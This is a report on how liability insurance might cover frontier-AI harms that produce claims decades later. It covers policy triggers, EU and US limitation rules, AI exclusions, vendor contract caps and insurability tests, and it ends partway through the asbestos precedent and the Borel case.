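# Insuring frontier AI harms that surface decades after deployment

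## Why some AI harms may produce claims decades later

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or business owes others. Most of the harm it deals with comes to light quickly. When a driver hits a cyclist, for example, the cyclist claims within months and the insurer closes the file a year or two later. Asbestos is the standard precedent for harm that stays hidden. People who breathed it in often fell ill decades later and sued companies whose policies had long since lapsed. Long-tail liability is the usual name for exposure to claims that arrive years or decades after the act that caused the harm.

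Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, may come to face it too. A model released in 2027 could injure someone who doesn't sue until 2045. By then the developer may have merged, failed or dissolved, and the loss will fall on whoever is left: a successor company, the insurers of earlier years, their reinsurers, investors, taxpayers, or the injured person. Frontier models are too new to have produced a claim that late. The case for expecting such claims rests on how certain injuries develop, how long the law allows people to sue, and some guesswork about how people will use the models.

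### Late and large are different things

IRMI's trade definition of *long-tail liability* covers claims that reach final settlement only some time after the policy year has ended. The American malpractice insurer ProAssurance gives malpractice and certain child abuse cases as examples in *What's the Difference?* (2024). The definition does not depend on the size of the claim, so a single modest claim can be long-tail.

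Insurers call a risk "long-tail" when claims can arrive years after the events that caused them, but writers on AI often use "long-tailed" to mean something else. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a proposal for financing AI disasters, calls AI risks "long-tailed" because most uses pass without incident while a rare failure could do more damage than the insurance market can absorb. That describes a heavy-tailed risk, one whose rare worst outcomes are far larger than its typical ones. One of the proposal's examples, an AI-run cyberattack that cripples a power grid, would cause enormous damage, but people would know about it the same day.

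Heavy-tailed and long-tail losses need different remedies. An insurer needs a lot of money at short notice to cover a heavy-tailed loss, while for a long-tail loss it has to keep money safe for decades and guess in 2027 what doctors will know and courts will award in 2045. A harm can be both. If a widely used model slowly injured a small fraction of its users, there would be many claims and they would come late.

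### Which year's policy pays

An insurer collects a premium, the price of the cover, at the start of a policy year. It sets aside part of its premiums as a reserve for the claims it expects to pay, including claims for injuries that have happened but haven't been reported. It may also buy reinsurance, so that another company shares the loss. An insurer learns within a year or two whether it charged enough to cover car accidents, but it can sell cover for a slow disease at the wrong price for a decade before the first claim comes in.

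Liability policies deal with this delay in two main ways. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy period, however much later the claim arrives. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made while the policy is in force, and it usually excludes harm from before a specified retroactive date.

The American Academy of Actuaries' fact sheet *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) gives an example in which a medical accident happens in July 2002, the doctor notifies the insurer of a possible claim in July 2004, and the patient sues in July 2008. An occurrence policy for 2002 would pay. Under claims-made coverage, the 2004 policy would pay if it accepts notice of potential claims, and the 2008 policy would pay if it counts only a demand for money as a claim. Either claims-made policy would need a retroactive date no later than the accident.

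The AI case involves one more date because the release and the injury happen in different years. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027. A user's injury begins in 2032, worsens until the end of 2041 and then stabilises. The user sues in 2045 and wins $10 million.

Under occurrence cover, the 2027 policy pays nothing because nobody suffered harm that year. The standard American general liability form requires the injury itself to occur during the policy period, so the policies for 2032 to 2041 apply. How they should split the bill has long been disputed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts summaries of American law, set out the options in a 2018 draft reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies*. Most courts that have considered the question spread an indivisible harm evenly over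 the years in which it occurred, including years without insurance. That assigns $1 million to each year from 2032 to 2041.

If the developer stops buying cover at the end of 2034, the policies for the three insured years pay $3 million, and the developer pays the other $7 million if it still exists. A minority of courts instead use an "all sums" rule, which lets the policyholder claim the whole loss from any policy that covered part of the harm, up to that policy's limit, and then claim the remainder from another. With limits of $5 million a year, two of the three policies would cover the full $10 million.

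Some courts that spread losses by year take a middle position and do not charge the policyholder for years in which no insurer was selling the cover. The draft found the courts that follow the by-year method evenly split on this exception. It could matter a good deal for AI because insurers may withdraw from AI liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reported that insurers were already writing more AI exclusions into their policies. If insurers withdrew after 2034, a court that accepts the exception would put the whole $10 million on the insurers that sold cover from 2032 to 2034. Insurers that know this have another reason to avoid being among the last to sell AI cover.

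Under claims-made cover, the 2045 policy pays the whole award if its retroactive date is early enough, which depends on the policy's wording. The definition in the Virginia Administrative Code's *Rules Governing Claims-Made Liability Insurance Policies* covers "injury, damage, or wrongful act or omission" after the retroactive date, so one policy may require the 2032 injury to fall after that date and another the 2027 act. A developer that changed insurers in 2035 and accepted a retroactive date of that year would have no cover under either wording. If a developer had learned of the danger in 2038 and its policy accepted notice of potential claims, the 2038 policy could pay instead.

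| Developer's purchases | Occurrence cover | Claims-made cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every year from 2027 to 2045 | Policies for 2032 to 2041 share the loss | The 2045 policy pays if its retroactive date is early enough |
| Stops after 2034 | Policies for 2032 to 2034 pay $3 million, or more under some courts' rules | Nothing, unless a reporting extension reaches 2045 |
| Stops after 2031 | Nothing, because no injury had begun | Nothing, unless a reporting extension reaches 2045 and the policy looks to the act of 2027 |

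Occurrence cover does not cover an injury that begins after the last policy ends. People often describe it as remaining in effect after the company that bought it is gone, but this is true only for injuries that began before the last policy ended.

A reporting extension, or "tail", gives the policyholder extra time to report claims after a claims-made policy ends. The American Academy of Actuaries described a hybrid form that typically includes a seven-year extension, with an option to buy an unlimited one afterwards. A seven-year extension starting at the end of 2034 would expire at the end of 2041, too early for the claim in 2045. Insurers typically give individual doctors and dentists the extension free when they die, become disabled or retire. A failing AI company would have to pay for an unlimited extension when it had the least money to spend.

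Occurrence cover seems better for a future victim. But according to the fact sheet, it is usually the riskiest form for the insurer and the most expensive for the policyholder, and malpractice insurers often do not offer it because claims may come in years later. The premium for claims-made cover rises for about five to eight years and then approaches the occurrence price. That schedule suits a profession in which most claims arrive within those years, but the 2045 claimant sues thirteen years after the injury began.

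### Which AI harms could surface late

In the running example, the injury occurs five years after release, and the claim is filed thirteen years after the injury. The plausible causes of a late claim differ in which of these delays they lengthen and in how much evidence supports them.

Injuries to children have the firmest legal basis for late claims. In California, Section 352 of the Code of Civil Procedure, in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), pauses the time limit on a claim that arises in childhood until the claimant comes of age. The California Supreme Court traced the principle in the state's statutes back to 1863. If a child is injured at age five in 2032, the time to sue begins to run in 2045, when the child turns eighteen. This applies even if the injury was obvious from the start. The pause has exceptions. In a later case, the court compared the state's time limit for injuries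 suffered before birth, which keeps running through childhood, with the one for toxic exposure, which pauses.

According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, and accepted that the app could be a product. Such lawsuits are already testing existing insurance cover, but they concern harm that families noticed at once. No one yet knows whether years of talking to chatbots in childhood causes psychological injury that emerges only in adulthood, because these products have not existed long enough for anyone to follow a user from age five to twenty-five.

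Defects in AI-written code and AI-designed products are a more speculative source of late claims. A bug can sit unnoticed in a control system until an unusual input triggers it, and Trout lists a bug created by an AI agent among the errors that a technology company's professional liability policy might cover. Any estimate of how often AI-written code fails late, compared with code that people write, is guesswork. The argument is stronger for physical products, though AI has little to do with the delay. If an engineer uses a model to design a new coating or implant and the material causes disease after twenty years, the delay comes from biology, as it did with asbestos, but the model's developer becomes another possible defendant.

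Released model weights can also lead to late claims. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies, so a model from 2027 could still be running inside a product in 2044. In this case the long delay is between release and injury, and the claim may follow the injury within months. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how other firms integrate, fine-tune and redeploy such models, which spreads an error in the original through many later applications. Copies persist, but it is much less certain that many people will still rely on a seventeen-year-old model, given how fast better ones replace it. The risk is probably concentrated in equipment that nobody wants to modify, where old software tends to survive.

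Tran also argued that small errors and biases may build up unseen in long-lived systems such as public services and critical infrastructure. This is plausible, but Tran supports it with reasoning rather than measurements. Many of the slow harms on the list, such as the erosion of shared knowledge or shifts in social norms, matter little to an insurer because, though serious, they would not give any particular person a claim for damages.

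Other AI harms are apparent almost immediately, such as when a chatbot defames someone, an agent makes a bad trade, a model reproduces a copyrighted text, or an attacker uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers. The victim usually knows within days or weeks. Litigation may take years, but the insurer knows the claim exists and can set aside money for it. Present evidence suggests that most AI claims will be of this kind and that a minority of unknown size will surface late. Within that minority, children's claims are the ones whose timing insurers can predict from existing law.

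### The legal clocks

How late a claim can arrive depends on the law as much as on the injury. A limitation period is the time a victim has to start proceedings. Under a discovery rule, that period begins only when the victim knew, or should have known, of the harm and its cause. Insurers dislike this rule because a disease that takes thirty years to appear can produce a valid claim after thirty years. A statute of repose sets an outer limit by barring claims once a set time has passed since a fixed event, usually the sale of the product, even if the victim could not have known of the harm.

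The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It sets two time limits on claims. Article 16 gives the injured person three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Article 17 ends the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear.

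The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which has a ten-year limit with no extension for latent injury and left it unclear whether software was a product. For a model released in 2027, the ordinary limit expires in 2037 and the extended one in 2052. A user who sues in 2045 has a claim only for a personal injury whose symptoms were slow to emerge, and only if they had no reason to know of it before 2042. Psychological injury qualifies if it is medically recognised. The longer period does not cover damaged property or corrupted files, so someone whose data is destroyed by a software bug in 2040 has no claim under the new directive.

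The rules for children differ from California's. Article 16 preserves national rules that suspend the three-year period, which may protect minors. Article 17 has no such exception. As worded, it means that a five-year-old whose injury was obvious in 2032 loses the claim in 2037 unless a parent or guardian has sued by then.

Software raises a further difficulty, because its makers keep changing it. The explanation is in the recitals to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that the legislators finalised that September. A new expiry period starts after a "substantial modification", and one can come about through a software update or through an AI system's continuous learning. Ordinary updates leave the original date alone. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

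- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or raises the level of risk.

A security patch to the 2027 model in 2030 would leave the limits at 2037 and 2052. An unforeseen update in 2030 that let the model operate medical equipment would probably move them to 2040 and 2055. Under this wording, a developer that foresees a wide range of later changes in its first risk assessment may keep the earlier expiry date, even if those changes add new dangers. No court has yet had to decide how broadly this applies.

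The ability to send updates also extends a developer's exposure. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which could be the most important defence for a latent AI harm. But the relevant knowledge includes anything that emerged while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can still send updates has control. If researchers identified the danger in 2033 and the developer was serving the model until 2035, the defence fails. Member states may also remove the defence for specific categories of product.

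The Directive does not displace national claims based on fault, which have their own time limits. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier to bring, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

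Time limits in the United States vary by state, and only some states have statutes of repose for products. A federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025 would set a national rule for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a four-year period, which may be paused for minors, running from when the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The clause has no outer limit, so a claim in 2045 or even 2065 would be in time if discovery came late enough. The National Law Review noted that the bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment. Whether or not the bill passes, an insurer pricing cover in 2027 cannot assume that the same time limits will apply in 2045.

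### Proving the cause after twenty years

A claimant who sues within the legal time limit must still show that the model caused the injury. In a 2045 claim over a model used in 2032, the claimant would have to establish which version the user dealt with, what it produced, what the deployer (the business that built the model into its own product) had added, and how the output led to the harm. The developer may have replaced the model dozens of times since then. The logs may be gone, and the staff who understood the system may have left. Causation is harder still to prove for psychological injury, because depression at twenty-five has many possible causes and no medical test can show that a chatbot was responsible.

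Some of these difficulties exist from the start. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argued that developers disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that liability is hard to establish even when the harm is recent. Trout doubted that courts would hold developers liable for various harms arising from interactions among many AI agents, because nobody could attribute the cause. Losing records over two decades can only make liability harder to establish.

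The European rules are meant to make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain the AI system's inner workings. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

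The disclosure duty and the presumption of defect help late claimants less than they appear to. The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log that the developer lawfully deleted in 2036. Courts presume a defect when a product lacks a legally required logging function, but a product that kept proper logs in 2032 had that function, whatever happened to the logs later. The claimant must still show that the defect was a likely cause of the harm, which is hard without any record of the model's output.

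Claims that nobody can prove cost insurers little, but proof of a defect in one case could help many other claimants. Under the recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every copy of a given model version is identical. One claimant with a well-kept archive, or one former employee with the right documents, could therefore settle the question of defect for everyone who used that version. The remaining claimants would still have to prove their injuries and what caused them, but their claims could all arrive within a few years of each other, against policies that insurers had priced separately.

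## What insurance frontier developers have in 2026

Frontier developers buy some liability insurance, but the amounts are small compared with the claims they already face. OpenAI's cover is the best documented. Insurance Journal (2025), summarising a Financial Times report from that October, said people familiar with the policy put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million. Another person said the amount was significantly lower. All agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims against the company.

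Thirty awards of $10 million would use up $300 million. But for a claim in 2045, the limit matters less than the dates the policy covers. A 2025 policy, whether occurrence or claims-made, would pay nothing in the running example because the release, the injury and the claim all come later.

Anthropic has already faced a bill larger than OpenAI's reported limit. In September 2025, according to S&P Global, it signed a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of pirating half a million books to train its chatbot. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, while a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), says the whole sum came from the company's balance sheet. Sellers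 (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported from the company's share prospectus that its insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. Anthropic therefore bore at least part of the cost, but how much its insurers contributed remains unclear.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered funding some of their cover themselves. Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which reproduces Financial Times reporting, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said OpenAI had considered "self insurance", which would mean setting aside investors' money to expand its cover. One of them said OpenAI had discussed a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. CSIS reported that Anthropic had explored one too. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber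 and platform liabilities since the 2010s.

CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because the developer's own money still pays the claims unless the captive buys reinsurance. A captive offers slightly more protection against late claims than that description suggests, because money in a separate, regulated company is harder for the parent to spend than money in its own bank account. A captive could therefore still hold funds in 2045 after its parent had failed. The amount would depend on what the parent had paid in while it was financially healthy, and self-insured employers in other industries have left too little behind. The reports describe only discussions about a captive, which do not set aside any money for claims.

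### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator on October 26, 2026. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to Sellers, the filing also shows rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which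 protects a company's leaders if they are sued over their decisions.

Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, so the passage is weak evidence of how much cover insurers would sell. People in the insurance industry agree with it, though. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide the models. A single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for mature risks such as property, while frontier developers seem to be limited to the low hundreds of millions.

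The warning concerns heavy-tailed losses, and a shortage of capacity would not by itself stop anyone from insuring a single $10 million claim in 2045. Anthropic could pay that claim today from its own cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had about $131 billion on hand, enough for 13,100 such awards, and put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Because the cash is not a reserve, Anthropic can spend it on chips in 2028, and a claimant in 2045 has no special right to whatever remains.

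### How insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most American companies carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Insurers wrote most of these policies before generative AI spread, so the policies rarely mention it, but they are usually understood to cover AI claims. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

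Insurers are now moving to exclude AI-related claims. The Insurance Services Office, which publishes the standard policy language that many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions in 2025, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products and services that have AI built into them. CSIS interprets this to mean that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved, however weakly.

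This wording removes nearly all of a frontier developer's business from cover, because all its products incorporate AI, while a deployer loses cover for one part of its business. To sue the developer, the injured user in 2045 must allege that its model caused the harm, and that allegation is enough to trigger the exclusion.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. An insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase. AIG has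 also said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. So far the filings mainly show that insurers want the option to exclude AI claims. CSIS expects that the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

Some insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. A business that reads only the overall limit may think it has ten times the AI cover it really has.

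CSIS attributes the retreat to litigation. It cites a count in which American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, but the count starts before ChatGPT existed, when there was little to sue over. The count's 137 percent rise in the latest year is better evidence, as is Wolfe Research's estimate that American businesses faced about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before.

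Its other main exhibit is a grid showing whether eight types of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, nine have limited cover and 90 are excluded. But the grid adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions, and many of the gaps exist because each type of insurance is meant for different losses. Employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for patent disputes. The grid is more useful for showing which cover is available. Bodily injury, the loss in the running example, is among the few AI harms that general liability and product liability policies still cover, but the new general liability exclusions can remove that cover.

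The exclusions are worse for people injured later than for those injured earlier. Someone injured in 2025 by a model of that time could perhaps still claim decades later against a 2025 occurrence policy that never mentioned AI. For a model released in 2027, only policies sold in 2027 or later could cover the injuries. In the running example, the relevant policies run from 2032 to 2041. If all of them carry an exclusion, a developer that has bought insurance every year since 2027 has no more cover for this claim than one that bought none.

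Even a policy with no AI exclusion may not cover a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it in the lawsuits over its social media platforms. An insurer's duty to defend is normally wider than its duty to pay damages, because it can arise from allegations that the policy might cover, whether or not they prove true. An insurer with no duty to defend will therefore rarely have to pay damages. These disputes often depend on how plaintiffs describe the defendant's conduct. General liability policies cover accidents, so a family that accuses a company of deliberately designing a product to keep children hooked may strengthen its own case but weaken the company's claim on its insurers. Lawsuits over chatbots and minors could raise the same problem.

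### What the specialist policies cover

A small market now sells the AI cover that ordinary policies are dropping. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley, another specialist, now asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before insuring them. According to CSIS, limits in this market reach at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Deloitte has predicted that AI insurance could be a $4.7 billion market worldwide by 2032, a little over three times the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

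The fullest survey of these products comes from the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. They cover quite different things:

- Munich Re's aiSure can pay a business for its own financial loss when a model performs badly, and the business need not face any legal claim.
- Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers damages and legal costs when a model underperforms, including through errors and invented answers.
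- AXA XL extends its cyber policies to cover poisoned training data, negligent infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own generative models.
- The Chinese state insurer PICC is piloting a policy for AI-generated content that infringes copyright, portrait rights or someone's reputation.

Carrier Management (2025) dates aiSure to the end of 2018, so the market is older than ChatGPT. Most of these policies are still designed around the commercial risks of a business that uses AI, such as the model failing, the model copying something, or a regulator issuing a fine. Those losses appear within months. A psychological injury to a user could instead emerge over ten years, and PICC's policy, for one, would not cover it.

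PICC's wording is also plainly claims-made, since it covers only formal claims first filed during the policy period. Professional liability and cyber insurance, the models for much of the new market, usually work the same way. The 2045 claimant could collect only if the developer were still buying such cover that year, with an early enough retroactive date.

Suppose it managed that, with a limit of $50 million a year. If many users discovered their injuries at about the same time and all sued in 2045, only that year's policy would pay, and it would run out after five awards of $10 million. Occurrence policies with the same annual limit for the ten years from 2032 to 2041 would provide $500 million in all, enough for fifty such awards.

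A claims-made insurer can also withdraw cover between the injury and the claim. If researchers published evidence of harm in 2043, the insurer could raise its price, add an exclusion or refuse to renew in 2044. It would have collected premiums for 17 years and would owe nothing for past injuries, unless someone had already sued or the policy accepted early notice. Victims are therefore most likely to lose the policy's protection when the harm becomes known. Being able to withdraw is the main attraction of claims-made cover for insurers, and it is why one might agree to sell AI cover at all.

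### How vendor contracts pass the loss to deployers

When a hospital or bank builds a model into its own service, its contract with the developer determines which of them ultimately bears a loss. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". Other providers offer comparable terms.

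Suppose a clinic pays $200,000 a year to use a model in its patient chatbot. If a patient sues the clinic and wins $10 million, the clinic can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. Its own insurance might not cover the rest, because general liability policies for businesses like it may soon carry an AI exclusion.

Delay could shrink even that small recovery. An engineering firm might use a model in 2028 to design an implant, cancel its subscription in 2029 and face its first injured patient in 2032. The quoted clause supports reading either the design work or the injury as the "event giving rise to liability". The cap would be the previous year's fees under the first reading but zero under the second, because the firm paid the developer nothing in the twelve months before the injury.

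OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property and promise to reimburse customers who are sued for infringement over the models' output. Sellers reported that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which may be promises of this type. The exception doesn't cover death, bodily injury, discrimination or defamation. Copyright owners tend to find infringements quickly, so customers still bear the risk of the harms that could take longer to surface.

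These caps bind only the customers who agree to them. An injured outsider can still sue the developer, so a cap doesn't directly reduce what the developer might owe the 2045 claimant. A cap matters most when the claimant sues the deployer instead, perhaps because the deployer is easier to identify or is the only company left. CSIS cites Mobley v. Workday, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, as a current example of a lawsuit that names the deployer but not the model's developer.

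Large customers have less power to negotiate than their size suggests, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in December 2025 that standard contract clauses leave most businesses with liability that the large vendors have declined. CSIS partly defends the developers, arguing that a company that cannot price its own exposure can hardly be expected to take on its customers' as well. But a small deployer is even less able to price the risk and more likely to have closed by 2045.

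### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial and concern whether an insurer can price the risk, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law. The Geneva Association applied all nine to generative AI in 2025 and graded each as a minimal challenge, some challenge or a violation of the traditional standard.

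| Test | What an insurer needs | The association's concern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a pattern someone can estimate | Without systematic checks on outputs, nobody can tell whether failures are random | Some or minimal challenge |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can survive | Faulty code or errors in critical sectors could cause massive disruption | Violation |
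| Average loss | A moderate typical loss | Misinformation and regulatory fines could be very costly | Violation |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Data are scarce now, but should be sufficient in the medium term | Some or minimal challenge |
| Information asymmetry | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them | Violation |
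| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | Some challenge |
| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to satisfy buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer them | Some challenge |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Some challenge |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | Some challenge |

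All three violations are actuarial. The Geneva Association's summary lists them as excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetry. At one point, CSIS mistakenly lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Only one of the nine tests, either randomness or loss frequency, presented a minimal challenge. Frequency seems more likely because the association expects the data to improve.

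The maximum loss is a problem because one widely used model can fail everywhere at once. An insurer may then receive claims together from a thousand customers whose risks it had treated as separate. Insurers call this accumulation, and it affects how much capital they must hold.

The verdict on average loss is more debatable. CSIS supports it with losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and treats both as cases of a system confidently generating false content. But the settlement was about pirated books, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. An insurer could cover chatbot errors and copyright claims separately and face a much narrower range of losses in each.

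Information asymmetry has the strongest support. In a 2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's market participants, also cited by CSIS, insurers admitted that they often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in the ordinary course of business. A customer that knows its system is unsafe has more reason to buy cover and, once covered, less reason to fix the system, which is moral hazard. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers require audits, outside certification and incident reports as conditions of cover. A legal requirement might achieve more. In November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Such checks could give insurers evidence for what they currently have to take on trust.

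The association calls its grades "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion. The grades also cover businesses that use generative AI in general. A frontier developer is probably harder to insure on the maximum loss criterion, because every customer's failure can be traced to it.

Delay makes several of the nine tests harder to meet, though none of them is about delay. The clearest case is loss frequency. The association is optimistic because it expects claims to accumulate over the next few years, but that data will not include claims that surface after 18 years. An insurer that studied AI losses in 2032 would see defamation, copyright and faulty advice, and might conclude that it understood the risk. Average loss would depend on what juries award in 2045. Information asymmetry would also widen, since a developer may notice worrying signs in its users years before any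 of them sues.

### Whether the market will catch up

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of uninsurability are exaggerated. Insurance history partly supports them. The Geneva Association points out that electricity, the internet and mobile phones all lacked suitable cover at first. The earliest cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow protection with very low limits, and insurers expanded them as they gained experience. Exclusions can also help the market develop, because a business whose existing policies no longer cover AI unintentionally and at no extra charge has a reason to buy dedicated cover.

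Demand doesn't seem to be the obstacle to insuring AI. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 business insurance buyers in six countries. Over 90 percent said they would value cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association was surprised that so many would pay more, and advised caution. More than 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms also believed they already had such cover, which is a riskier assumption since the exclusions of 2026. The keenest buyers were heavy users of AI and firms that had already suffered a serious failure. Carrier Management interprets this as a warning to insurers that the riskiest customers will be the first to buy.

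The optimistic view is probably right for claims that arrive quickly. When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price or defames a stranger, the result is a claim that an insurer can count, and insurers will learn a lot about what to charge from a few years of such claims.

Cyber insurance is a poor comparison for claims that arrive late. Companies usually learn of a cyberattack within weeks or months, so an insurer that sets its price too low can correct the mistake by the following year. Even so, the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, CSIS estimates. An insurer covering injuries that develop slowly would not get such early warning. The Geneva Association recommends simulations where historical loss data is missing. These can help estimate how an outage would spread between companies, but they can't show whether ten years of talking to a chatbot harms a child.

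Specialist insurers already offer $25 million to $50 million of coverage, enough for a $10 million award. The difficulty is that an insurer would have to commit in 2027 to coverage lasting until 2045, at a price it could not correct afterwards, whereas the market has so far grown by selling policies that insurers can reprice or withdraw every year.

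## Asbestos: how old policies came to pay for later disease

For decades insurers sold asbestos manufacturers occurrence policies, the kind of cover that AI insurers now avoid. AM Best's December 2025 *Best's Special Report* puts the eventual cost to American insurers at $100 billion, and claims are still arriving.

### From the first warnings to Borel

Asbestos is a group of minerals that builders and shipyards used for insulation and fireproofing. The fibres that workers inhale stay in their lungs, and the tissue reacts to them for decades. The resulting diseases include asbestosis, a chronic and sometimes fatal lung disease, and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. RAND, an American research organisation, puts the delay before symptoms appear at about 40 years. Mesothelioma has no other known cause, so a diagnosis is strong evidence that asbestos made the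 patient ill.

Doctors had recognised asbestosis long before the lawsuits began. *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit appeal ruling that opened the way to mass asbestos litigation, describes a case that an English doctor found in a textile worker in 1924. By the mid-1930s the medical profession accepted the hazard. But in 1945 researchers who surveyed insulation workers in US Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. Ninety-five percent of those workers had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to become detectable. In 1965 another team examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and abnormalities in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience.

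AI insurers could easily repeat the mistake of 1945. A 2031 study that found no lasting harm among users of a model released in 2027 would have followed them for four years at most.

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He had known the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it dissolved in the lungs. No manufacturer had warned him otherwise, and none had tested its products' effects on the people who worked with them. He sued eleven manufacturers in October 1969, developed mesothelioma and died before the trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436.24. Four companies had already settled for a total of $20,902.20, and the judge had removed a fifth company from the case. The remaining six owed the other $58,534.04.

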